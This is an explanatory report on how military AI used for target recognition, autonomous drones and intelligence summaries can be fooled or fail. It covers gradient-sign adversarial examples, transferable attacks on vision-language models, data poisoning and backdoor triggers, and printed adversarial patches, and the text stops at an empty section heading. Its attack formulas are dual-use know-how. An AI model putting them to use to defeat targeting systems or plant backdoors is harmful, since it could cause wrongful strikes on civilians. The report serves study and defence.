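# Adversarial manipulation and reliability of military AI: target recognition, autonomous vehicles and intelligence summaries

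## How armed forces use AI to recognise targets, steer vehicles and summarise intelligence

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in images and signals, steer drones and ground vehicles, and summarise large volumes of intelligence. Most of this software relies on machine learning. A training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its answers fit a large collection of examples, so programmers do not write the rules for telling a tank from a tractor. The trained software is called a model. Models sort data far faster than people can, but they also make mistakes, some accidental and some deliberately caused by an enemy.

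The best-documented example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting units. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main industrial partner. The Maven Smart System, one product of the programme, is a map-based platform on which staff view intelligence, examine possible targets and plan strikes. Every US regional command used it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Pentagon officials quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said the system had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, and credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran. These figures measure the system's reach and speed,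 but not how often the targets were the right ones.

This growth stems from a shortage of analysts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, describes drones over Iraq and Afghanistan that filmed around the clock while nobody reviewed the footage. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting staff of about 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that did the same work in the Iraq war.

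### From sensor to strike

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from first observing a target to attacking it. It begins when a sensor records the target, such as a missile launcher at the edge of a wood. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a hypothetical force that hunts for such a target with three kinds of sensor. Electro-optical cameras take ordinary pictures. Synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and assembles the echoes into an image, so it works at night and through vegetation. Signals intelligence collects radio and other electronic emissions.

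Software then searches each of these feeds to detect objects, which means finding and locating them, and to classify them, which means identifying what they are. The Maven Smart System shows each detected object inside a yellow box on the user's screen. Other software combines and compares feeds from different kinds of sensor so that one can correct another, a step called sensor fusion. For example, if the radar shows a large metal object where the camera shows only leaves, someone should look again. The platform also brings in information other than live sensor data, such as the positions of friendly forces and civilians. CSIS reports that the US command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024.

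At the Council on Foreign Relations' panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguished between discovering a target, which AI may assist, nominating it for attack, and approving the strike, which usually falls to a three-star commander. In deliberate targeting, staff nominate and vet the target ahead of time. In dynamic targeting, they react to a target that has just appeared, and the whole process can take less than ten minutes. Shanahan worried that heavy pressure to find more targets could make approval a formality.

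Once a user has chosen a target on the Maven Smart System, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects through the same sensors.

Human review protects some parts of this chain better than others. In the RAND scenario, people check only the positive detections, so they can reject a false alarm but are never shown a launcher that the software has missed.

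A correct detection can also end in a wrong strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, retells the survivor's account that the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If the account is true, the software still detected the vehicle correctly, but that detection could not show whether the people inside were fighters.

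### Where vehicles and language models enter the chain

A self-steering drone or ground vehicle runs a short version of the chain on board. Its perception software uses camera images and other sensor readings to estimate where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, then passes the result to the steering software. Many drones don't use such software. The Shahed-136 drones that Iran has launched in large numbers mostly fly a pre-programmed route, and the speakers at the Council on Foreign Relations agreed that AI had played little part in drones until the last couple of years.

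Onboard perception matters most when jamming, which drowns out a signal, cuts the drone's link to its pilot. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes drones that need different amounts of human control. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that dives onto its target and explodes, could keep pursuing a target after losing the data link, but a human operator flew most of the mission. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets, and the drones could correct their flight paths after losing radio contact. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone as able to find, select and attack targets with no operator. The less a human operator is involved, the less chance anyone has to notice that a drone's perception has failed. The United States is putting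 more emphasis on such drones, and in September 2026 it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for its drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text and produce text in reply, help process information between the sensors and the human decision. According to CSIS, analysts using the Maven Smart System can question it in ordinary English, upload documents for analysis, or look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from image-recognition models. One anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, though this is an insider's estimate and not a published measurement. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, supplied these functions when the Iran war began. The Pentagon has since labelled Anthropic a supply-chain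 risk in a dispute over limits on Claude's use, and Pentagon contractors must remove Claude from the products they provide to the department.

A written summary is harder to check than a yellow box drawn on an image. An analyst can compare the box with the picture beneath it at a glance, but checking a summary means going back to the documents, which is the work the summary should save.

### Classifiers, detectors and thresholds

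A *classifier* gives one label to a whole image. It works well on images already cropped around a single object. Zhang and colleagues cite academic classifiers that correctly identify more than 99 percent of the vehicles in a public set of radar images, where each image is centred on one vehicle and there are only ten types.

Sensors in the field do not deliver such pictures. An aerial image may contain forty vehicles or none, so the software has to be a *detector*, which finds each object, draws a box around it and names it. A detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier. It can overlook a vehicle, split one vehicle into two, or misname a vehicle it has boxed correctly. Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on an existing public data set in which the same ten types of vehicle appear in larger radar scenes, and it reached 57 percent on a measure that gives credit only when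 both the box and the name are right. The two percentages come from different measures, so one should not be subtracted from the other, but a classifier's high score is clearly a poor guide to how well a detector will do.

A detector also gives each object a *confidence score*, usually between 0 and 1, based on how strongly the object matches the patterns the model learned in training. When a model gives a score of 0.9, it may be right far less than nine times in ten, especially in conditions that are new to it. The operator sets a *decision threshold*, and the system reports only objects that score above it.

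Here is an invented example. A detector examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers and 900 are civilian trucks.

| Threshold | Launchers reported | Launchers missed (false negatives) | Trucks reported as launchers (false positives) | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 135 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 360 | 21% |

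A *false negative* is a real target that the system misses, and a *false positive* is a reported target that isn't there. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the number of missed launchers from 40 to 3 but raises the number of trucks wrongly reported from 9 to 360. Every row uses the same model, so changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Only a better model or better data can reduce both at once. A force that is searching a region for later inspection may accept the error rates in the bottom row. Even in the top row, nine of the 69 vehicles attacked by a weapon that fires on these reports would be civilian.

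The result also depends on how rare the target is. If only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers and the threshold stays at 0.7, the detector still finds eight in ten launchers and mistakes one truck in twenty for a launcher. It now correctly reports 8 launchers but also reports about 50 trucks as launchers, so roughly six in seven reports are false. A claim that a system is "95 percent accurate" is therefore close to useless without the number of real targets among the objects the system examined.

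To hide a launcher, an enemy only has to lower its score below the threshold, not to zero. A *decoy*, a false object built to pass for a real target, has to score above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues point out that many false positives would tie up the people who review them, until the force that owns the system has to ignore it.

### Three sources of error

Deliberate manipulation is the source of error that attracts the most research. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The attacker calculates which small changes will move the model's score the most. Older methods of manipulation include decoys, camouflage, jamming and *spoofing*, which replaces a signal with a false one that the receiver accepts. Language models have their own weaknesses, such as *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides text in a document that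 the model follows as an instruction.

Even without enemy interference, models also fail when conditions differ from their training data. Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone in high desert and ran three detectors on the footage. None had "Jeep" among its categories, and two were not designed for desert. With no attack under way, two detectors recognised the Jeep as some kind of vehicle, but the third often labelled it a building. Armed forces constantly encounter unfamiliar conditions in war, including smoke, snow, damaged equipment and vehicles that crews have modified in the field.

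A model that works perfectly can still propose the wrong target if its input data is wrong or outdated. If a database lists a building as a barracks years after the army has left it, the software may locate the building exactly, match it with the right entry and propose a strike on civilians. Better image recognition would not prevent this error. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, brought the problem to wide public attention.

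Manipulation, unfamiliar conditions and old data require largely different remedies. To counter manipulation, a force can keep the details of its models secret and employ a *red team*, a group authorised to attack its own side's system to find weaknesses. Unfamiliar conditions require new training data and tests in the places where the system will operate. If the problem is old data, somebody needs to check dates and sources. Outside observers cannot tell from a destroyed building which of these problems led to the strike.

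### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A *decision-support system*, such as the Maven Smart System, proposes or ranks options, including targets, for a person to decide on. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The V2U is an autonomous weapon system if the Ukrainian description is right.

US policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how advanced the technology is. The categories between full autonomy and direct control are weapons that an operator supervises and can halt, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. It applies only to weapons, so software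 that only recommends targets appears to fall outside it, however much a strike depends on the recommendation. According to a CNN report carried by the local station KTVZ, commanders are accountable for lethal decisions, but the law sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the kill chain.

The boundary is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts the tanks down one by one, it is unclear whether a person or the machines selected those targets. With decision support, a person formally decides, but *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can leave very little of the decision to that person. Retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed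 up 'kill chain,' not control it* that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. When a person has only a few minutes for each target, their formal approval does not prove that the system only supports the kill chain.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory and computer experiments show what attacks are possible, but they often give the attacker advantages that an enemy in the field may lack, such as full knowledge of the model or the ability to alter an image file directly. An attack that succeeds under those conditions proves that a weakness exists, but does not show whether anyone could exploit it in a war.

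Trials with real cameras, radars and vehicles show which attacks work in practice. A printed pattern that fools a recognition model in a computer test must also work at a distance, through dust and from a bad viewing angle. Each trial shows this only for the models and conditions the researchers tested, and armed forces seldom let outsiders test the models they use.

Wartime reports rarely explain why the events they describe happened. Shabibi notes that the number of early US strikes in which Maven's algorithms played a part remains classified, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether software contributed to a given error. Governments and manufacturers also have reasons to exaggerate successes and keep quiet about failures. Even a destroyed decoy proves only that the enemy fired at it, not whether a person or a program mistook it for a real target.

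## Theory and computer experiments: why image recognition can be misled

In 2013, researchers led by Christian Szegedy found that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a quick way to calculate such changes, the fast gradient sign method. Stronger attacks have since replaced it, but most still start from the same calculation.

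### The gradient-sign attack

Training works by lowering a number called the *loss*, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. For each of the model's internal numbers, or *weights*, the training procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture. The attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together these values form the *gradient* of the loss, written ∇L. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

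x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture and x′ is the altered one. The sign function replaces each value with its sign, +1 or −1, so no pixel changes by more than ε.

A hypothetical model shows how such small changes add up. For a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, it multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the model classifies the picture as a missile launcher. Some weights are positive and others negative, and their average size, ignoring the sign, is 0.01. One picture of a launcher scores +0.6. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.0001 on average, so all 10,000 lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, and the model no longer detects the launcher. A brightness change of 0.01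 is hard to see, because it is only about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

In general, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this shift grows with n while the change to each pixel stays equally small. In a picture of only 100 pixels with weights of the same size, the same step would shift the score by 0.01.

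Random noise does far less damage because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. If every weight in the example has a size of exactly 0.01, noise that randomly brightens or darkens each pixel by 0.01 typically shifts the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attack causes. A model can therefore handle grainy images well and still fail under attack.

### What changes in deep networks

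Modern image recognition uses deep networks, which pass a picture through many layers of calculation, so no pixel has a single fixed weight. The gradient still gives each pixel's effect on the loss, but only for pictures very close to the original. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that one straight step still works, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. In their tests, a network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6 percent, so most of these errors would pass even a strict confidence threshold.

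Later measurements contradict part of this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's response bends more along the direction of the attack than along a random direction, so the network is not simply "too linear". The bending also limits what one large step can do. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites early tests on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, in which the one-step attack caused errors on 63 to 69 percent of images with step sizes from 2 to 32. Making the step sixteen times larger therefore barely helped. Attackers can do better by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) dates this iterative version to 2016.

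### Hiding an object and disguising it

In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular answer, for example that a tank is a bus. The attacker then measures the loss against the desired answer and moves the pixels so as to lower it:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇L for the desired answer)

In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong class, as harder than attacks that aim for any error, particularly when the model treats the true and target classes as very different. If a classifier has only two classes, such as military and civilian, the two kinds of attack are the same, because any error produces the other class.

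An attacker can hide an object from a detector by lowering the confidence score of every box the detector might draw around it. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf tried this at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They trained YOLOv3, an older detector, on footage of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. They then calculated a single faint pattern to lay over whole video frames, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps.

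The researchers calculated this pattern only from vehicles 1,500 metres away. On daytime infrared footage from the other distances, it cut the detector's average score for correct boxes and names from 0.55 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same strength left the score at 0.55, so the drop came from the particular arrangement of the pixels. A pattern calculated from two vehicles also cut the score on the seven others from 0.62 to 0.02.

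These patterns worked much less well on other cameras, for which the researchers had trained separate detectors. The daytime infrared pattern cut the score on visible-light footage by 29 percent, and the visible-light pattern cut the score on night-time infrared footage by only 2 percent. An enemy using such patterns would need to know which sensor the force uses as well as which detector.

### How much the attacker has to know

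The TNO researchers carried out a *white-box attack*, with full knowledge of the model, including its weights. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has no access to the model. The attacker can instead train a stand-in model, use it to calculate the altered images and hope that they also fool the real one. If they do, the attack *transfers*.

In a RAND study based on a hypothetical hunt for a high-value enemy asset, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, ships and dogs, each 32 by 32 pixels. They tested a simple network that classified 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. More accurate networks exist for this task, but the team had to train many models and chose one that trained quickly. They attacked it with the gradient-sign method in five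 cases.

| What the attacker knows | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and network design, but not the weights | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Network design only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither training data nor design | 55 | 18% |

The best-informed attack left the network less accurate than random guessing, which is right 10 percent of the time with ten classes. Keeping the network completely secret from the attacker raised accuracy by only ten percentage points. When the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different sensor, accuracy under the black-box attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

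These figures probably overstate how well attacks transfer in general. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that anyone who trains a network on them may end up with nearly the same network. An enemy that must collect its own pictures of another country's missile launchers may build a much poorer stand-in for the network it wants to fool.

The team also tried two defences. In one, *shelved models*, a force splits its training data, trains a separate model on each part and puts only one into service. If an enemy steals that model, the force replaces it with another from the shelf. However, each model learns from less data. Under the black-box attack, three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept only 10 to 12 percent accuracy, compared with 18 percent for the single model. That is hardly better than the 8 percent the single model keeps when an enemy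 knows everything about it, so shelving makes sense only if theft is very likely.

The other defence scrambles each picture before the network processes it, for instance by shuffling its pixels in a secret order. This made the attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. It also cut the network's accuracy by 20 percent, because shuffling destroys the patterns among neighbouring pixels that such networks rely on.

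### Frigates disguised as civilian ships

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) found much less transfer when it tested photographs of frigates. Its researchers had already trained a *generator*, a network that produces images, to draw patterns on such photographs that made a classifier mistake the frigates for civilian ships. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) tested whether such patterns would also fool classifiers other than the one used to train the generator.

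Researchers built seven classifiers with between 18 and 101 layers. Four learned from 3,600 photographs of frigates and cruise ships, and three from 93,000 photographs of many kinds of military and civilian ship. Each made at most three errors on 191 test photographs. The researchers then marked by hand, in 500 photographs of frigates, the part of each ship where a generator could draw a pattern. They blurred the edges of this area and made the pattern slightly transparent to imitate paint. As a check, they filled the same area with a checkerboard or pieces of a cruise ship. All the classifiers still confidently recognised the frigates as military, so covering part of a ship was not enough to fool them.

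One generator, trained against an 18-layer classifier from the frigate and cruise-ship group, produced a pattern that fooled that classifier on five of six test photographs. The pattern fooled a 34-layer classifier with the same training photographs on one of six, and had no effect on the three classifiers trained on the larger collection. Another generator, trained against an 18-layer classifier from the larger collection, produced a pattern that fooled that classifier easily and also fooled the 18-layer frigate and cruise-ship classifier on one of six photographs.

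The results show no clear pattern. The second generator did more damage to a 50-layer classifier trained on different photographs than to one trained on the same photographs, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. There were only six test photographs, so each one accounts for 17 percentage points, and Løkken and colleagues call the results somewhat inconclusive.

The researchers also trained a generator against four classifiers at once, with the more modest aim of making each less than 25 percent confident that a frigate was military. Each classifier then classified at least two of the six frigates as civilian ships, but still classified at least one as military. The researchers tested this pattern only on those four classifiers, so the result does not show that it would fool a classifier not used in training.

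FFI's result may differ from RAND's partly because RAND's attack could change every pixel, whereas FFI's had to fit on part of a ship. The training data also seems to matter. Løkken and colleagues suspect that the narrower collection of frigates and cruise ships was too limited to train their first generator to fool classifiers that had seen many other ships.

### Transfer to vision-language models

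Attacks that can change every pixel now transfer much better, even to the largest commercial models. A *vision-language model* is a language model that also accepts pictures. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers representing the picture's content, and the language model works from that list. Freely available encoders represent pictures in a similar way to the encoders in commercial products.

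Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used three such encoders as stand-ins. They altered a source picture until the encoders represented it much like a quite different target picture. Earlier attacks had compared the pictures only at an encoder's final layer, which can produce changes that work on only one encoder. Nie and colleagues compared them across several late layers, switched off random parts of the encoders during the calculation, and favoured changes that worked about equally well on all three. They did not query the commercial models while calculating the attack.

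An attack counted as a success if a model's description of the altered picture matched its description of the target closely enough. On average, 77.1 percent of attacks succeeded across ten commercial models, including 77.2 percent on GPT-5.4, 81.6 percent on Claude 4.6 and 80.9 percent on Gemini 3.1. The best earlier method averaged 65.5 percent. Success depended heavily on how much the attacker could alter the picture. On six of the models, the success rate fell from 81.4 to 47.7 percent when the maximum change to each pixel was cut from 16 brightness steps to 8.

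Asking a model to reason for longer did not reliably help. On the newer GPT-5.5, the attack success rate rose from 64 percent without reasoning to 70 percent with a high level of reasoning, probably because the model starts from a representation that is already wrong and further reasoning builds on the error.

Attackers with access to a vision-language model can calculate an attack using only its image encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes such an attack, which needs much less computing power than one calculated on the whole model and still works well on several models.

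Nie and colleagues used everyday photographs, so their success rates may not carry over to aerial or radar images. But their results weaken the case for relying on secrecy. An armed force that builds on a commercial model may keep its own software secret, but the attack needed only free encoders similar to the one inside the product.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses that a model acquires in ordinary training. In *data poisoning*, an attacker instead plants false or harmful material in the training data. Van Lier and colleagues describe the usual aim as corrupting the learning process so that the model performs worse. For example, if many of the tanks in a training set are labelled "truck", the model learns to confuse the two. A general loss of accuracy is fairly easy to notice because the model does badly in ordinary tests.

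A *backdoor* is harder to find. The attacker adds a few training pictures that combine a particular mark, the trigger, with a false label. The model learns the normal task from the other pictures, and from these few it learns to give the false label whenever the trigger appears. It then performs normally in every test that leaves out the trigger, including tests by a buyer who doesn't know what to look for. When the enemy later puts the trigger on a real vehicle, the model gives the false label.

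FFI's project shows where such pictures could enter a training set. Its researchers downloaded their photographs from a website for ship enthusiasts, where any user can upload a picture and state the type of ship. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with those pictures, but checking a collection of that size is difficult. If 100 of 93,000 photographs carried a trigger, an inspector who looked at 500 chosen at random would have a 58 percent chance of seeing none of them. The number of altered photographs needed to create a backdoor depends on the model and the trigger.

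Models that start from someone else's weights carry a similar risk, since the buyer may never see the original training data. TNO's detector, for instance, started with publicly available weights and was then trained to recognise military vehicles. A force can reduce the risk by recording where its data and weights come from, limiting who can change them and keeping a separate test set that outsiders have never touched. Poisoning also affects language models, where the harmful material is text.

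### Defences in software

The most common defence is *adversarial training*. Developers repeatedly attack the model during training and add the altered pictures, with the correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 and cut their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4 percent. The test was lenient because it used the same one-step attack as the training.

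Researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews 186 adversarially trained models tested with AutoAttack and compares them with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model for each of three image sets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Image set and largest change per pixel | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, under attack |
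|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 steps | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 of 255 steps | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4 of 255 steps | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest model in the review dates from 2024, so the table may miss later progress. It shows a large improvement over RAND's undefended network, but even the best ImageNet model misclassifies more than a third of attacked pictures.

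The protection also lowers accuracy on normal pictures. Part of the gap in the table arises because the best ordinary models have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. An armed force would have this lower accuracy even if no enemy ever attacked.

Making a model robust to small pixel changes does not make it classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers that kept between 42 and 62 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "military plane", for example, and the other "container ship". Sixty people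 then chose between the same two labels. Each classifier matched an individual's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86 percent of the time.

The first average had to be 50 percent, because when two classifiers disagree and a person must choose between their answers, exactly one classifier matches the person. It therefore does not measure how well the classifiers match people overall. The experiment does show that none of the four was consistently the better match. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, but a robust model can evidently still make mistakes that a person would not.

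*Certified robustness* replaces testing with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. In the invented launcher model, a step of ε can shift the score by at most 100·ε, so a picture that scores +0.6 keeps its label as long as ε is below 0.006. In a deep network, the proof has to trace the possible changes through every layer, and the guaranteed size is often much smaller than the change the network can actually withstand. Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. The larger the majority, the larger the change that the system can withstand, with a small and known chance of error. Both methods cover only the type of change in the proof, so a guarantee against faint changes across a picture does not cover a bold pattern painted on a vehicle.

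Developers can also check or clean pictures before the model receives them. Van Lier and colleagues note that their pattern adds fine detail that a camera lens would normally blur. This detail makes compressed video files larger, and software can detect it by analysing how rapidly brightness varies across the frame. Such checks need few resources and leave the model unchanged, but an attacker who knows about them can look for a pattern that both passes them and fools the model.

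A force that discovers an attack can add examples of it to the training data. Zhang and colleagues consider this easy for any one attack and estimate that a software update could reach users within hours. It is harder to notice an attack designed to hide a target.

### Who controls the pixels

The researchers in all these experiments altered image files directly. To do the same, an enemy would need access to the images before they reached the model. Zhang and colleagues left this scenario out of their study of military feasibility because it requires a cyberattack, and an intruder with that much access could do more damage in other ways. van Lier and colleagues suggest that an attacker might reach the camera or its video stream during maintenance, through a software update or through a supplier. They think the layers of security around military systems make a successful white-box attack generally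 unlikely, but that its consequences could be severe. The intruder would also have to avoid suspicion. TNO's pattern hides every object from the detector, and operators might well notice if a detector that usually reports cars and people suddenly reported nothing.

Chen, in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, used a commercial wargame to simulate an air attack on an airfield. Without adversarial examples, the attackers destroyed their target in about six minutes and lost no aircraft. With adversarial examples, the attackers lost four aircraft and gave up after about 31 minutes. The simulation contained no image-recognition model. Chen instead represented the adversarial examples by lowering a setting for how well the reconnaissance aircraft could recognise the target, from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The simulation therefore shows what might happen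 if recognition failed that badly, but gives no evidence that an enemy could use adversarial examples to make it fail.

An enemy without access to the video stream can change only the scene in front of the camera. According to Wang and colleagues, printers cannot reproduce every calculated colour, the attacker can paint a vehicle but not the sky behind it, and light, shadow, viewing angle and objects in the way all alter the pattern before it reaches the sensor. FFI allowed for some of this by confining its patterns to the ship and imitating paint, but it did not paint a ship and photograph it at sea. When RAND printed its patterns and filmed them from a drone, they worked far less well than on the computer.

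## Outdoor trials: do printed patterns and reflectors hide targets from aerial sensors?

The usual tool for altering the scene in front of a camera is an *adversarial patch*, a printed or painted pattern on or near an object that makes a model miss or misidentify it. A patch is easy to see, unlike the faint changes that a digital attack spreads over a whole image. Most research on patches against overhead cameras still uses software to paste the pattern into existing photographs. Trials with a real vehicle and a camera high above it are rarer, and their results are weaker and less consistent.

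### What a printed pattern must survive

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, describe how to calculate a patch that should still work after printing. Their software starts with random colours, pastes the pattern onto cars in several hundred overhead photographs and runs the detector. It then adjusts the pattern, leaving the detector unchanged, to lower this total:

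L = S + a·N + b·V

S is the highest *objectness score* in the picture. An objectness score is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. N measures how far the pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce, and V measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The weights a and b set how much N and V count.

V matters because a distant camera blurs fine detail. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied its weight in computer tests. Without V, their pattern lowered the detector's scores by 33 percent on average. A moderate weight increased the reduction to about 80 percent. A very large weight made the pattern a nearly uniform colour, and the reduction fell to 47 percent.

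Light, angle and placement also vary, so at each step the software randomly changes the pattern's size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and searches for a pattern that works well on average. Aircraft can point in any direction in an aerial picture, so Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, rotated their patterns through 360 degrees and got mostly circular designs.

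Simulated snow, rain and fog gave a less clear result. Du and colleagues, like Woo and Lee, conclude that adding weather to the calculation does not help the attacker, because the resulting patches lowered objectness scores less. Woo and Lee also report *average precision*, which combines the share of real vehicles found with the share of detections that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The patches calculated with weather lowered average precision slightly more in every comparison. For a roof patch in clear conditions, for example, it fell to 4.1 with weather in the calculation and 6.0 without it.

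Distance is the hardest condition for a printed pattern to meet. Suppose each pixel of a camera 30 metres up covers one centimetre of ground. A four-metre car is then 400 pixels long in the image, and a one-metre patch on its roof is 100 pixels across. From 150 metres up, the same camera records the car as 80 pixels long and the patch as 20 pixels across. The car may still be easy to detect, but a three-centimetre stripe in the pattern is now narrower than a pixel and blends into the colours beside it.

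### RAND's Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues tested patches for RAND by having a professional drone photographer film a Jeep at heights from 0 to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Some runs had no patches. In others, the team fixed one or more to the Jeep or laid them on the ground along the route. The three detectors shared one design, Faster R-CNN, but were trained on different collections of overhead pictures. The conditions favoured the attack, because the team had full knowledge of each detector and used a method that had worked well in earlier physical tests.

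On the computer, the patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three detectors. Outdoors, they sometimes disrupted detection at low altitude. At 100 feet (30 metres), for instance, two of the detectors detected the patched Jeep as two separate objects. Above about that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly. Zhang and colleagues published sample frames but no detection rate for the outdoor footage, so the size of the effect at low altitude is unknown.

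Their drone flew no higher than 400 feet, whereas a surveillance aircraft might fly at 25,000 feet and look at a target 250 kilometres away. Extrapolating to such distances, they estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work, which would limit the method to targets that rarely move.

The estimate is less certain than the trial result because a surveillance aircraft carries a much longer lens than a small drone, which enlarges the patch along with the vehicle. The attacker needs the patch to be legible whenever the vehicle appears large enough to detect. RAND's patches did not meet this requirement with one camera and three detectors, but that does not establish a height above which every patch must fail.

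### Posters on car roofs in Adelaide

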